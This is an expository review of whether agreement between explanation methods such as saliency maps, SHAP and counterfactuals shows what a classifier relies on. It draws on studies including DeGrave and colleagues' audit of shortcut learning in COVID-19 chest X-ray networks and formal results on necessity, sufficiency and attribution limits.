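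Schuster and Boge require methods to share a goal, and they expect saliency maps, LIME and SHAP to have different sources of error. But their formulas don't measure independence, so two methods can get a perfect agreement score without either confirming the other. The gradient and the nearest counterfactual of a linear model are one such pair.

### The objection to agreement as evaluation

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) argues against using agreement to judge explanation methods at all. The paper responds to a dispute over attention weights, numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly it draws on each word. Jain and Wallace had argued in 2019 that attention weights don't explain a model's output, partly because the weights ranked words differently from two simple attribution methods. Other researchers then presented closer agreement with attribution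 methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, one built on integrated gradients and one on DeepLIFT. They used two kinds of classifier: a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two of the five datasets contained film reviews and three contained pairs of sentences. For 500 examples from each, they computed Kendall's τ, the rank correlation based on pairs of words:

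| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Attribution methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.43 means two methods put about 71% of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.11 means about 55%. Chance would give 50%. The averages leave out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version, because their similar algorithms would bias the result. On one set of film-review sentences, integrated gradients and the SHAP method based on it had a τ of 0.97 for the BiLSTM.

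Two methods can agree on one network but not on another. On those sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 for the BiLSTM but only 0.05 for DistilBERT. High agreement on one network therefore doesn't guarantee that either method can replace the other on a different network.

Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a measure of quality. If it were one, they reason, at most one of the tested methods could be close to an ideal explanation of DistilBERT. A ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, when two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no fact about which word is more important. Without a correct ranking for comparison, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

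In the linear model, the gradient and integrated gradients are both exact, yet they rank the two inputs in opposite orders, which gives a τ of −1. Disagreement between two explanations therefore doesn't prove that either is unfaithful.

Schuster and Boge defend the weaker claim that agreement is necessary but not sufficient. They argue that without a known correct explanation, consistency is generally the only way to increase trust.

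The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Schuster and Boge require agreement only between methods with the same goal. The gradient and integrated gradients measure different properties of the linear model, so their opposite rankings don't violate this requirement if the goals are defined precisely enough to distinguish those properties. The objection that several different rankings can be faithful is also weaker when two methods estimate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues found an average τ of only 0.28 between the two SHAP approximations, which are both supposed to estimate Shapley values. Either at least one of them estimates those values badly, or the differences are mainly among words with nearly equal scores. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two aren't interchangeable.

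But defining the goal more precisely also makes agreement less informative. If two programs compute exact Shapley values and remove features in the same way, they have to agree. Their agreement confirms that the programs work, but not that Shapley values computed this way answer the auditor's question. Methods with looser goals can make more varied errors, but they also have more legitimate reasons to disagree. Saliency maps and counterfactuals have looser goals, so it is hard to defend strictly requiring them to agree. Their agreement can still raise the probability that the model relies on a feature, if the auditor knows how often such methods agree on a wrong answer.

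Neely and colleagues have suggested two alternatives to using agreement as a test. In 2021, they recommended diagnostic tests of each method. In 2022, they suggested that people check whether explanations align with human intuition for the use at hand, which would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### From reliance to suitability

Even strong evidence of reliance doesn't establish valid reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning requires reliance on R, and 60% of the networks that rely on R reason validly. The rest also use a shortcut, or use R in the wrong way. If the explanations look the same in both groups, two independent explanations that raise the probability of reliance to 0.88 raise the probability of valid reasoning to only 0.88 × 0.6 = 0.53. More agreeing explanations couldn't raise it above 0.60.

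Philosophers have debated a similar gap. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opaque networks can help people understand the world, and that the main obstacle is usually link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. In Sullivan's view, people need only a rough idea of how the network works, and saliency maps go "a long way in determining the suitability of the model". Sullivan cites a tank classifier that relied on the time of day and the wolf classifier that relied on snow. A map can reveal such a proxy, so developers can reject the model.

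Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, give two reasons why saliency maps don't establish suitability. First, each map explains a single output, while suitability concerns the network's behaviour on many inputs. Inspecting a sample of maps may miss a problem. If a shortcut decides 2% of a network's outputs, there is a 36% chance that it decides none of the outputs for 50 randomly chosen pictures. Second, a map may be wrong even about its own picture, as the randomisation tests showed for some methods. Räz and Beisbart accept that maps can expose unintended features, but they find no guarantee that a model is fine when its map looks fine.

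Saliency maps are therefore better suited to rejecting a model than to approving one. But Clark and colleagues' experiment showed that a map highlighting a watermark is not enough on its own to justify rejection.

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir suggest that if different interpretability methods identify the same features as most important, people need to know less about how the network makes its estimates. Sullivan (2022) replies in the same book, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*. Sullivan agrees, but maintains that validating a model depends largely on evidence from outside it.

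The probability example supports this emphasis. Perfect explanations that made it certain the network relies on R would raise the probability of valid reasoning only from 0.53 to 0.60. Outside evidence that 90% of networks relying on R reason validly would raise it from 0.53 to 0.79 with no further explanations.

Sullivan also describes a network that predicted the risk of death for pneumonia patients and classified those with asthma as low-risk. The association in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals already gave these patients special treatment. A saliency map and a counterfactual could both correctly point to asthma, and a doctor would recognise asthma as medically relevant. Using the network to decide who needs treatment would still be dangerous. The problem can be found by knowing how hospitals treat patients with asthma, not by getting more explanations to agree on the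 feature.

Räz and Beisbart reply that evidence about the model can't be neatly separated from evidence about its link to the world. Whether a network relies on spurious features depends on which features it uses and how it combines them, and these are facts about the network. The 60% figure illustrates their point, because an auditor who wanted to improve it would need to know what else such networks use. Räz and Beisbart suggest that mathematical guarantees of good worst-case performance are one way to make reliance on spurious correlations less likely.

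Sullivan later became more critical of the explanation methods themselves. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation simplifies a network from how the network simplifies the world. On the standard that Sullivan adopts, an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. For example, the ideal gas law falsely assumes that particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the result. Leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations both often fail this standard. If a saliency map and a counterfactual leave out the same influential feature, their agreement makes the omission harder to notice.

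The amount of evidence needed to approve a model depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan (2022, *Philosophy of Science*) argues that greater risks call for stronger outside validation and more transparency about a model's inferences. Suppose approving an invalid model is c times as bad as rejecting a valid one. The auditor should then approve a model only if the probability of valid reasoning exceeds c / (1 + c). At a probability of 0.53, that means approving only if c is below about 1.1. For a medical classifier with c = 20, the threshold is about 0.95. Agreement cannot raise the probability that high while the probability of valid reasoning given reliance remains 0.60.

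## When both methods point to a shortcut in chest X-rays

In 2020, many research groups published neural networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks of this kind and examined them with saliency maps and generated images in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Both methods pointed to features unrelated to the disease, such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. This is a clear case where agreement between the two methods is evidence against a model's reasoning.

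### Confounded training data

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce at first, so developers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding.

Their Dataset I follows the usual arrangement. It combines 408 X-rays from GitHub-COVID, a repository of images from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 from ChestX-ray14, which come from a single American hospital. All 312 positive images come from GitHub-COVID. A program that labelled images by their source alone could therefore get every positive image right and mislabel only 96 of the 112,216 negative ones.

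A common measure of such classifiers is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The program that recognises only the repository would have an AUC of 0.9996 without using any information from the lungs.

In Dataset II, the 96,270 negative X-rays come from one hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several, at a different time and with different equipment and routines. The dataset looks fairer despite these differences because all its images come from one region of Spain and the same research team released them. The X-ray beam entered the patient from the front in 58% of the positive images but only 5% of the negative ones, so guessing from the beam's direction alone would give an AUC of 0.77.

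DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, an image classifier that several of the published COVID-19 systems had also used, on each dataset. They repeated the training with five random divisions of the data and report these average AUCs:

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

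The three researchers describe the drop for Dataset I as a loss of half the network's predictive performance. As a share of performance above chance, the loss is 47% for Dataset I and 60% for Dataset II. The University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, also put the loss at half when it announced the published version.

Simpler networks also lost performance at new hospitals. Another possible cause of the drop was that journal figures tend to show more obvious cases of the disease. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues relabeled Dataset II, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap in performance remained, and they concluded that shortcuts were the best explanation.

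The drop alone would not have shown that. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 British hospitals, taking positive and negative images from the same national database (*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, 2024). These networks performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients in Spain. Using one database for both kinds of image avoids the crudest form of confounding, but a network can still fail abroad, and finding out why requires looking at the features it uses.

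### Saliency maps and generated X-rays

For the saliency maps, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here x′ is a random COVID-negative X-ray from the training data, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over both. The maps often marked the side markers, the edges of the image, and arrows and other annotations that occurred only in GitHub-COVID. In the map for one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and the map for another marked only the diaphragm. Some maps also marked the lungs.

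To check whether these pixels mattered, they took 100 X-rays that the network had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest scores with the corresponding pixels from an average positive X-ray. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did. This makes it more plausible that some of the low scores Arun and colleagues found reflected what the networks used rather than faulty maps.

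The generated images came from CycleGANs, pairs of generators that learn to convert images of one kind into another and back. One generator, G, turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and the other, F, did the reverse. Training minimised

L = L_GAN(G) + L_GAN(F) + E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

where x is a negative and y a positive X-ray. The first two terms are the usual losses for training a generator against a discriminator. The other two penalise any difference between the original and the result of converting it there and back, which keeps the generated X-ray similar to the patient's own.

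In the generated positive X-rays, both lungs were cloudier, as a radiologist would expect with COVID-19. But the generators also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders.

This formula doesn't include the classifier. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that CycleGANs learn "without respect to a particular classifier". Their errors are therefore less likely to coincide with a saliency map's errors than are those of a search that follows the classifier's gradient. However, a CycleGAN would alter the markers just as often if the classifier ignored them, so an altered marker alone doesn't show that this classifier learned to use the marker, only that a network could have learned to do so from the data.

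The two methods weren't completely independent either, because both compare positive with negative X-rays from the same data. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is large where an image differs from typical negative ones, which is also where a CycleGAN has to change it.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered X-rays to the classifiers. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II. An AUC of 0.11 means that the classifier scores an originally negative X-ray above an originally positive one 89% of the time. The altered X-rays count as counterfactual explanations of the classifiers only because of this result. It also suggests, as DeGrave and colleagues argue, that the CycleGANs altered most of the features the classifiers used. But the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, so a classifier that relied on only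 one of them could have produced the same reversal.

### Swapping the markers

DeGrave and colleagues had to edit the images to separate the effects of these features. They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray without changing the rest of either image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Because the shoulders tend to sit higher in positive images, they also copied the shoulders of a negative X-ray into its top corners and compared the effect with that of copying random patches there.

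The table gives the classifier's output in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. Zero means p is 50%. The last column, calculated from the reported p-values, is the number of random patches that had a larger effect than the edit.

| Edit | Before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray, marker from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
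| Positive X-ray, marker from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray, shoulders raised | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Second negative X-ray, shoulders raised | −8.75 | −3.33 | 6 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray, marker not highlighted by the map | −1.78 | −1.77 | About 250 of 1,000 |
| Positive X-ray, marker not highlighted by the map | 6.26 | 6.35 | About 900 of 1,000 |

The new marker raised the first patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. The positive X-ray still had a predicted probability of 98.7% after its marker was removed, so other features must have supported that prediction. The marker very strongly influenced both outputs, but at a 50% threshold it would not have flipped either label by itself.

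The last two rows are a useful check on the saliency maps. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, saliency methods highlighted a watermark almost regardless of what the network had learned about it. Here the maps did not highlight some markers, and swapping those markers had almost no effect. This is encouraging, but it rests on one pair of X-rays whose markers were highlighted and one pair whose markers were not. The random patches show that a marker mattered more than an arbitrary edit to the same image, but not how often markers matter across thousands of patients.

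### Agreement about the lungs

The two methods also agreed about the lungs, which some saliency maps marked and which the CycleGANs made cloudier in the positive X-rays they generated. An auditor who saw only these results might have approved the classifier, because both methods pointed to the feature that radiologists use.

According to DeGrave, several groups that developed COVID-19 detectors had shown only one to three saliency maps each. So few maps can easily fail to show a problem, especially if the developers choose which ones to print. Janizek told the Allen School that the problems become clear only after someone looks at many images.

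The agreement about the lungs may even have been correct, because a classifier can use both the lungs and the markers. Agreement between the two methods on either feature is evidence that the classifier uses it, but doesn't rule out that it also uses the other. Partial reliance on the lungs offers little protection against the marker's influence. The first patient in the table had the same lungs before and after the swap, and the marker alone raised the predicted probability to 50%.

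The evidence about the markers is also stronger than the evidence about the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues edited markers and shoulders separately but did not do the same for the lungs. The claim that the classifiers used signs of disease therefore depends on the saliency maps, generated images that changed several things at once, and whatever performance remained at new hospitals.

They estimate that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. About half of it disappeared on the other dataset, and they argue that some of the rest may come from shortcuts that work in both. For example, they show that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either dataset, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher.

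These two examples would explain little of the remaining performance. Men were more common among the positive patients in both datasets, but guessing from sex alone gives an AUC of only 0.54. The beam's direction would probably mislead a network at the new hospitals, because X-rays taken from the front were less common among positive images than negative ones in Dataset I (26% against 40%) but far more common in Dataset II. Patient positioning is a better candidate, since DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in both datasets. Their estimate is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts. Auditors should still consider the possibility, because a shortcut that works at both hospitals will not cause a drop in accuracy.

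Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers eventually audited hundreds of networks and that architecture made little difference. Janizek said collecting better data had a much larger effect.

### Adding one disease at a time

Many newer X-ray networks give scores for several diseases at once. Such a network can use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, for example because very ill patients often have both. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *RoentMod* with a tool that adds signs of a disease to an existing X-ray.

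RoentMod takes an X-ray and a short description, such as "left upper lobe mass", and redraws the image with a diffusion model trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. As with the CycleGANs, the network under test has no influence on the edit, but here the researchers choose which feature to change. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. Cooke and colleagues tried eight diseases or abnormalities and dropped two. For the other six, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of the images.

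They added each of the six findings to X-rays that had none and recorded how the scores for all six changed. They tested four networks. Two came from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on X-rays from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the other on four collections. The other two were the foundation models Ark+ and Google's ElixrB. To make the scores comparable, they converted each score to its percentile among the same network's scores for the whole collection.

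When Cooke and colleagues added one finding to an X-ray, the scores for the others changed in all four networks. Ark+ was affected least, but adding a lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. Adding other findings raised ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs) by 58 to 75 points.

A large rise in percentile doesn't necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis. Only 0.3% of the NIH X-rays show a hernia, so a hernia score that rises from the 10th to the 60th percentile has changed a lot but is still far below the scores that would normally indicate one.

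Cooke and colleagues added saliency maps as a second source of evidence after their 2025 preprint. For each combination of added and predicted finding, they selected the ten pairs of X-rays whose scores had changed most and the ten whose scores had changed least. They averaged the differences between the maps before and after the edit. In the TorchXRayVision network trained on NIH images, the maps changed around the added finding, not where the predicted one would normally appear. Both the edit and the maps therefore suggested that the network was using the wrong disease.

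The saliency maps add less evidence here than the change in scores. Adding a mass changes the pixels in one place, and a saliency method may highlight a conspicuous object there regardless of what the network has learned about it. The change in scores is direct evidence that the edit affected the output.

A change in score after a finding is added to an image doesn't always show that the finding was responsible. The generator also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other findings and in 92% of those for oedema. A higher score for an enlarged heart after adding oedema may therefore be correct, but a higher score for a hernia is harder to explain this way.

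Whether using another disease is a shortcut also depends on what the score should mean. Pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer, so a lung mass makes pneumonia more likely. Using the mass is reasonable if the score is supposed to be the probability that the patient has pneumonia, but it is a shortcut if the score is supposed to measure visible signs of pneumonia.

### Retraining with edited X-rays

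Cooke and colleagues then trained a new network on 65,315 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. They labelled each finding they hadn't requested with the rate at which radiologists had seen it in similar edits. For example, an image with an added enlarged heart was labelled 0.46 for oedema. The table compares the new network's AUCs with those of the TorchXRayVision network trained only on real NIH images. PadChest is the Spanish collection that supplied the negative images in DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset II.

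| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

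The gains were mostly smaller in Spain, and detection of lung masses became slightly worse there. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the edited images, because the two networks had different training sets. The older network may have trained on some of the NIH test images, which would inflate its NIH results. Ark+, which trained on much more data, was still far better at detecting pneumonia in PadChest, with an AUC of 0.877.

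Retraining removed most of the unwanted increases in other scores. But the new network tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, apparently because each synthetic X-ray had only one requested finding. Cooke and colleagues call this a "reverse" shortcut. A patient with both a hernia and fluid around the lungs could get a lower hernia score because of the fluid. A saliency map that showed only the size of each pixel's influence could mark the fluid for both networks, even though the fluid would raise the hernia score in the old network and lower it in the new one.

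## What disagreement between the two methods shows

In the chest X-ray studies, saliency maps and generated images mostly pointed to the same features. When they differ, the mismatch can look like a sign of a shortcut. Suppose the heatmap of a smiling face marks the mouth, but the counterfactual changes the watermark instead. An auditor might conclude that the network uses the watermark and that the heatmap missed it. If the two are reversed, the auditor might conclude that the counterfactual missed the watermark.

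The mismatch alone is weak evidence about whether the network relies on the watermark. In the illustrative example from the discussion of agreement, each method points to a region with probability 0.8 if the network relies on it and 0.3 if it doesn't. With independent errors, the probability that the counterfactual changes the watermark while the heatmap leaves it unmarked is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the network relies on the watermark and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if it doesn't. An auditor who initially saw a 50% chance that the network relies on the watermark should lower it to 43%.

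The inference is much stronger once the auditor has checked the counterfactual. A false alarm is unlikely if only the watermark changed, the original classifier's output flipped, and the same edit also flips the output for other pictures. With a false-positive rate of 0.02 instead of 0.3, the probability that the classifier relies on the watermark rises to 92%. The checked counterfactual alone would have given 98%, so the evidence for reliance comes from the flip, and the heatmap's disagreement slightly weakens it.

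An unchecked mismatch has several other possible causes, and with some of them both explanations are correct.

### OR and AND

Suppose the smile classifier has only two inputs, a smile and a watermark, each either present (1) or absent (0). Under the rule OR, it outputs "smiling" if at least one is present, and under AND, only if both are. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) uses these two rules to compare Shapley values with counterfactual explanations.

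For a face with both features and a baseline with neither, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2 under both OR and AND. The first feature added gets all the credit under OR, as in the small network in the earlier example, and the second gets it all under AND. Averaging over both orders gives the same result.

The counterfactuals are not. Under AND, removing either feature flips the output, so there are two counterfactuals with one change each. Under OR, the only counterfactual removes both features. If the watermark is the shortcut, an auditor who changes nothing else will see this:

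| Smile | Watermark | Answer under OR | Does changing the watermark flip it? | Answer under AND | Does changing the watermark flip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Smiling | No | Smiling | Yes |
| Present | Absent | Smiling | No | Not smiling | Yes |
| Absent | Present | Smiling | Yes | Not smiling | No |
| Absent | Absent | Not smiling | Yes | Not smiling | No |

Under OR, the network answers "smile" if a face is smiling or watermarked, so changing the watermark alone never flips the answer for a smiling face. If the face has both features, a counterfactual search that can change only one will find nothing. An auditor who tests only smiling faces could therefore approve a network that calls every watermarked face a smile. Changing the watermark on an unsmiling face flips the answer every time.

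If the network needs both a smiling mouth and the watermark to output "smiling" (the AND case), a heatmap of Shapley values marks both features, but a counterfactual may change only the mouth. The two explanations then seem to disagree about the watermark, although both are correct.

A small change in a threshold can change which features must be altered to reverse a decision without changing their Shapley values. The same paper simulates a lender that refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. For one refused applicant, the paper considers only the loan amount and the annual income. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5, and replacing either with its average value would reverse the refusal. If the threshold were 2.5 percentage points lower, both would have to be replaced, but their Shapley values would still be 0.5.

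### Scores, decisions and directions of change

Most saliency methods explain a score, whereas a counterfactual explains a decision. In another example from the paper, three features that all equal 1 produce the score

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22

and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. A₃ has the largest Shapley value, 10, compared with 6 for each of the others. But removing A₃ still leaves a score of 2, and the decision doesn't depend on A₃ for any values of the other two. If A₃ is a watermark, the heatmap will be brightest there and no minimal counterfactual will change it. The watermark raises the score a great deal without affecting the decision.

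The opposite can also happen. Take the score

A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

with the same threshold. Removing any one of the three features reverses the decision, yet A₃ has a Shapley value of 0, because it raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others. With A₃ as the watermark, the heatmap leaves the watermark blank and a counterfactual changes it. This is the pattern that made the auditor suspect a shortcut, and here the suspicion is correct.

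The two methods may also consider changes in different directions. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers "yes" if x₁ − x₂ > 1. Its input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). Replacing inputs with zeros never changes the answer from "no", so methods that work this way can give both x₁ and x₃ a score of 0, even though x₃ never matters and raising x₁ above 2 would flip the answer. A counterfactual search can find that change because it isn't limited to values between the input and the baseline. Similarly, hiding parts of a face that has no watermark can't show what the network would do if someone added one.

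### Necessity and sufficiency

A counterfactual that changes one feature tests whether that feature is necessary but, as Mothilal and Tan point out, not whether it is sufficient. When two features are both present, each is sufficient but not necessary if the model computes their OR, and necessary but not sufficient if it computes their AND.

Shapley values are closer to a measure of sufficiency. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define two probabilities over a chosen collection of inputs, for a condition c and an output y:

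Sufficiency = P(output is y | c holds)

Necessity = P(c holds | output is y)

A feature's Shapley value is provably the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of a set of other features. That average hides whether a model predicts "smiling" when either a smile or a watermark is present (OR) or only when both are (AND), but the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity show the difference. If all four combinations of smile and watermark are equally common, the watermark's sufficiency for "smiling" is 1 under OR and 1/2 under AND. Its necessity is 2/3 under OR and 1 under AND.

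Another measure, the degree of responsibility, also distinguishes the rules. It equals 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the feature and flips the output, with every change in the set needed for the flip. The watermark's responsibility is 1/2 under OR, where the smile has to change too, and 1 under AND. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) uses an approximation of this measure to rank pixels, then searches for separate parts of a photograph that are each sufficient for its label when a plain colour covers the rest.

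Real classifiers can often reach the same label from any of several parts of an image. In one photograph that ResNet-50 labels "tennis racket", three parts are each sufficient for that label. Two include some of the racket and the third is part of the player's shorts, which gives slightly higher confidence (0.25) than the other two (around 0.23). A counterfactual that removed only the racket might leave the label unchanged because of the shorts. In 48% of 3,923 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing classifiers, a search for sufficient parts found at least two that didn't overlap and that each kept at least 90% of the original confidence.

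The type of network also matters. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided 5,000 photographs into 49 patches each and looked for the smallest sets of patches that kept 90% of the original probability. They removed patches from these sets and counted the remaining combinations that kept at least half of the original probability. ResNet-50 averaged 297 such combinations per photograph, while Swin-T, a transformer, averaged 7,268.

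Jiang and colleagues compare older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 to a logical OR over several small groups of patches, any one of which can be enough for the label. Most transformers instead build confidence from many patches together, so losing one lowers it only somewhat. Covering a shortcut can therefore leave the label unchanged in either type of network. An auditor can learn more by also recording the score, which should barely change if another group of patches is enough by itself, but should fall if the covered patches were contributing to a total.

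### How far two correct explanations can diverge

A sufficient set of pixels and a necessary set must overlap if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of a picture never changes a label that a smaller part already produced. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) calls a set sufficient if it gives the original label when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking it changes the label. In both cases, no smaller part of the set may do the same.

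For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If they shared none, masking the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set visible and the label would stay the same, so the masked set wouldn't be necessary. Therefore, if a heatmap presents one region as sufficient and a counterfactual presents another as necessary, and the two regions don't overlap, at least one of the explanations is wrong.

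Image classifiers aren't monotonic, however. Kelly and Chockler show a small part of a ladybird photograph that ResNet-50 labels correctly. Revealing at most 20 more pixels changes the label to a newt, even though the network labels the whole photograph correctly. Two correct explanations can therefore share no pixels. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves that, for small enough tolerances, the sets must still overlap if one of them keeps its property no matter which other features are added to it. An auditor can look for violations of this condition by revealing more of the picture around the sufficient region and checking whether the label changes.

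A standard agreement score such as intersection over union may be low even when the regions overlap. In Kelly and Chockler's tests on three networks and three datasets, the sufficient sets found by their method covered about 4% of the image on average. Sets that were both sufficient and necessary and reproduced the original confidence covered about 53%. If a region covering 4% of the image lies entirely inside one covering 53%, their intersection over union is 0.08.

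The method that ranks the pixels also affects the result. With rankings from Grad-CAM, the average sufficient set was about 5% of the image for ResNet-50 but 61% for Swin-T. A heatmap and a counterfactual could therefore appear to disagree for one network and not for the other simply because Grad-CAM suits one of them better.

### What some attributions can't reveal about changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

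A small example shows the problem. Suppose a network's score is the sum of one function of the face and another of the watermark's strength w:

g(w) = −w + 2 ReLU(w − 0.5)

The picture has w = 1 and the baseline has w = 0. Since g(1) and g(0) are both 0, any complete and linear method gives the watermark a score of 0, yet strengthening the watermark to 1.3 raises the output by 0.3. Such a method would also give the watermark a score of 0 in a second network that ignores it, so it can't distinguish the two networks: its score depends on the difference between the endpoints, which is 0 in both. The plain gradient does distinguish them, because it is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second.

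The theorem extends this to any two ways in which an output might respond to a feature near a given picture. There are always two networks that respond in these two ways but give the feature the same attribution. Any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both terms refer to the rule's worst case. Suppose a rule flags every network that responds to the watermark with a probability of at least 0.8. It must then also flag some network that doesn't respond to it with a probability of at least 0.8. Flagging 80% of networks at random would do equally well.

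The theorem has two conditions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the auditor cares about, as a black image usually does, and the auditor must be unable to rule out networks with fairly complicated responses outside that range. Moderately sized ReLU networks can have such responses, but linear models can't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, occlusion or Grad-CAM, because they aren't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output responds.

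Because the theorem is about the worst case, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. One test was whether attributions could identify the features that changed the output most when varied within 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost every dataset. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but no method did so on images. The image result counts less against heatmaps because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually interpret whole regions.

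When integrated gradients give a watermark a score of zero but changing only the watermark flips the network's output, the zero is no reason to doubt the counterfactual. The counterfactual queries the network directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, though their method tries many values of the suspected feature. For ten watermark pixels and a network whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a response of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity. Testing a single edited picture takes much less computation, but if the output stays the same, other edits might still change it.

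### Spread-out cues, coarse maps and generator artefacts

Some disagreements arise because a heatmap can't represent the cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses three types of planted shortcut: a patch, a background and a colour cast. Suppose a classifier uses the colour cast and the counterfactual removes it by changing every pixel. If a researcher keeps only the brightest 5% of the heatmap, the intersection over union is 0.05, even if both explanations accurately describe the same cue. The brightest pixels may also lie on the intended object, as with the reddish tint that is strongest on the lips.

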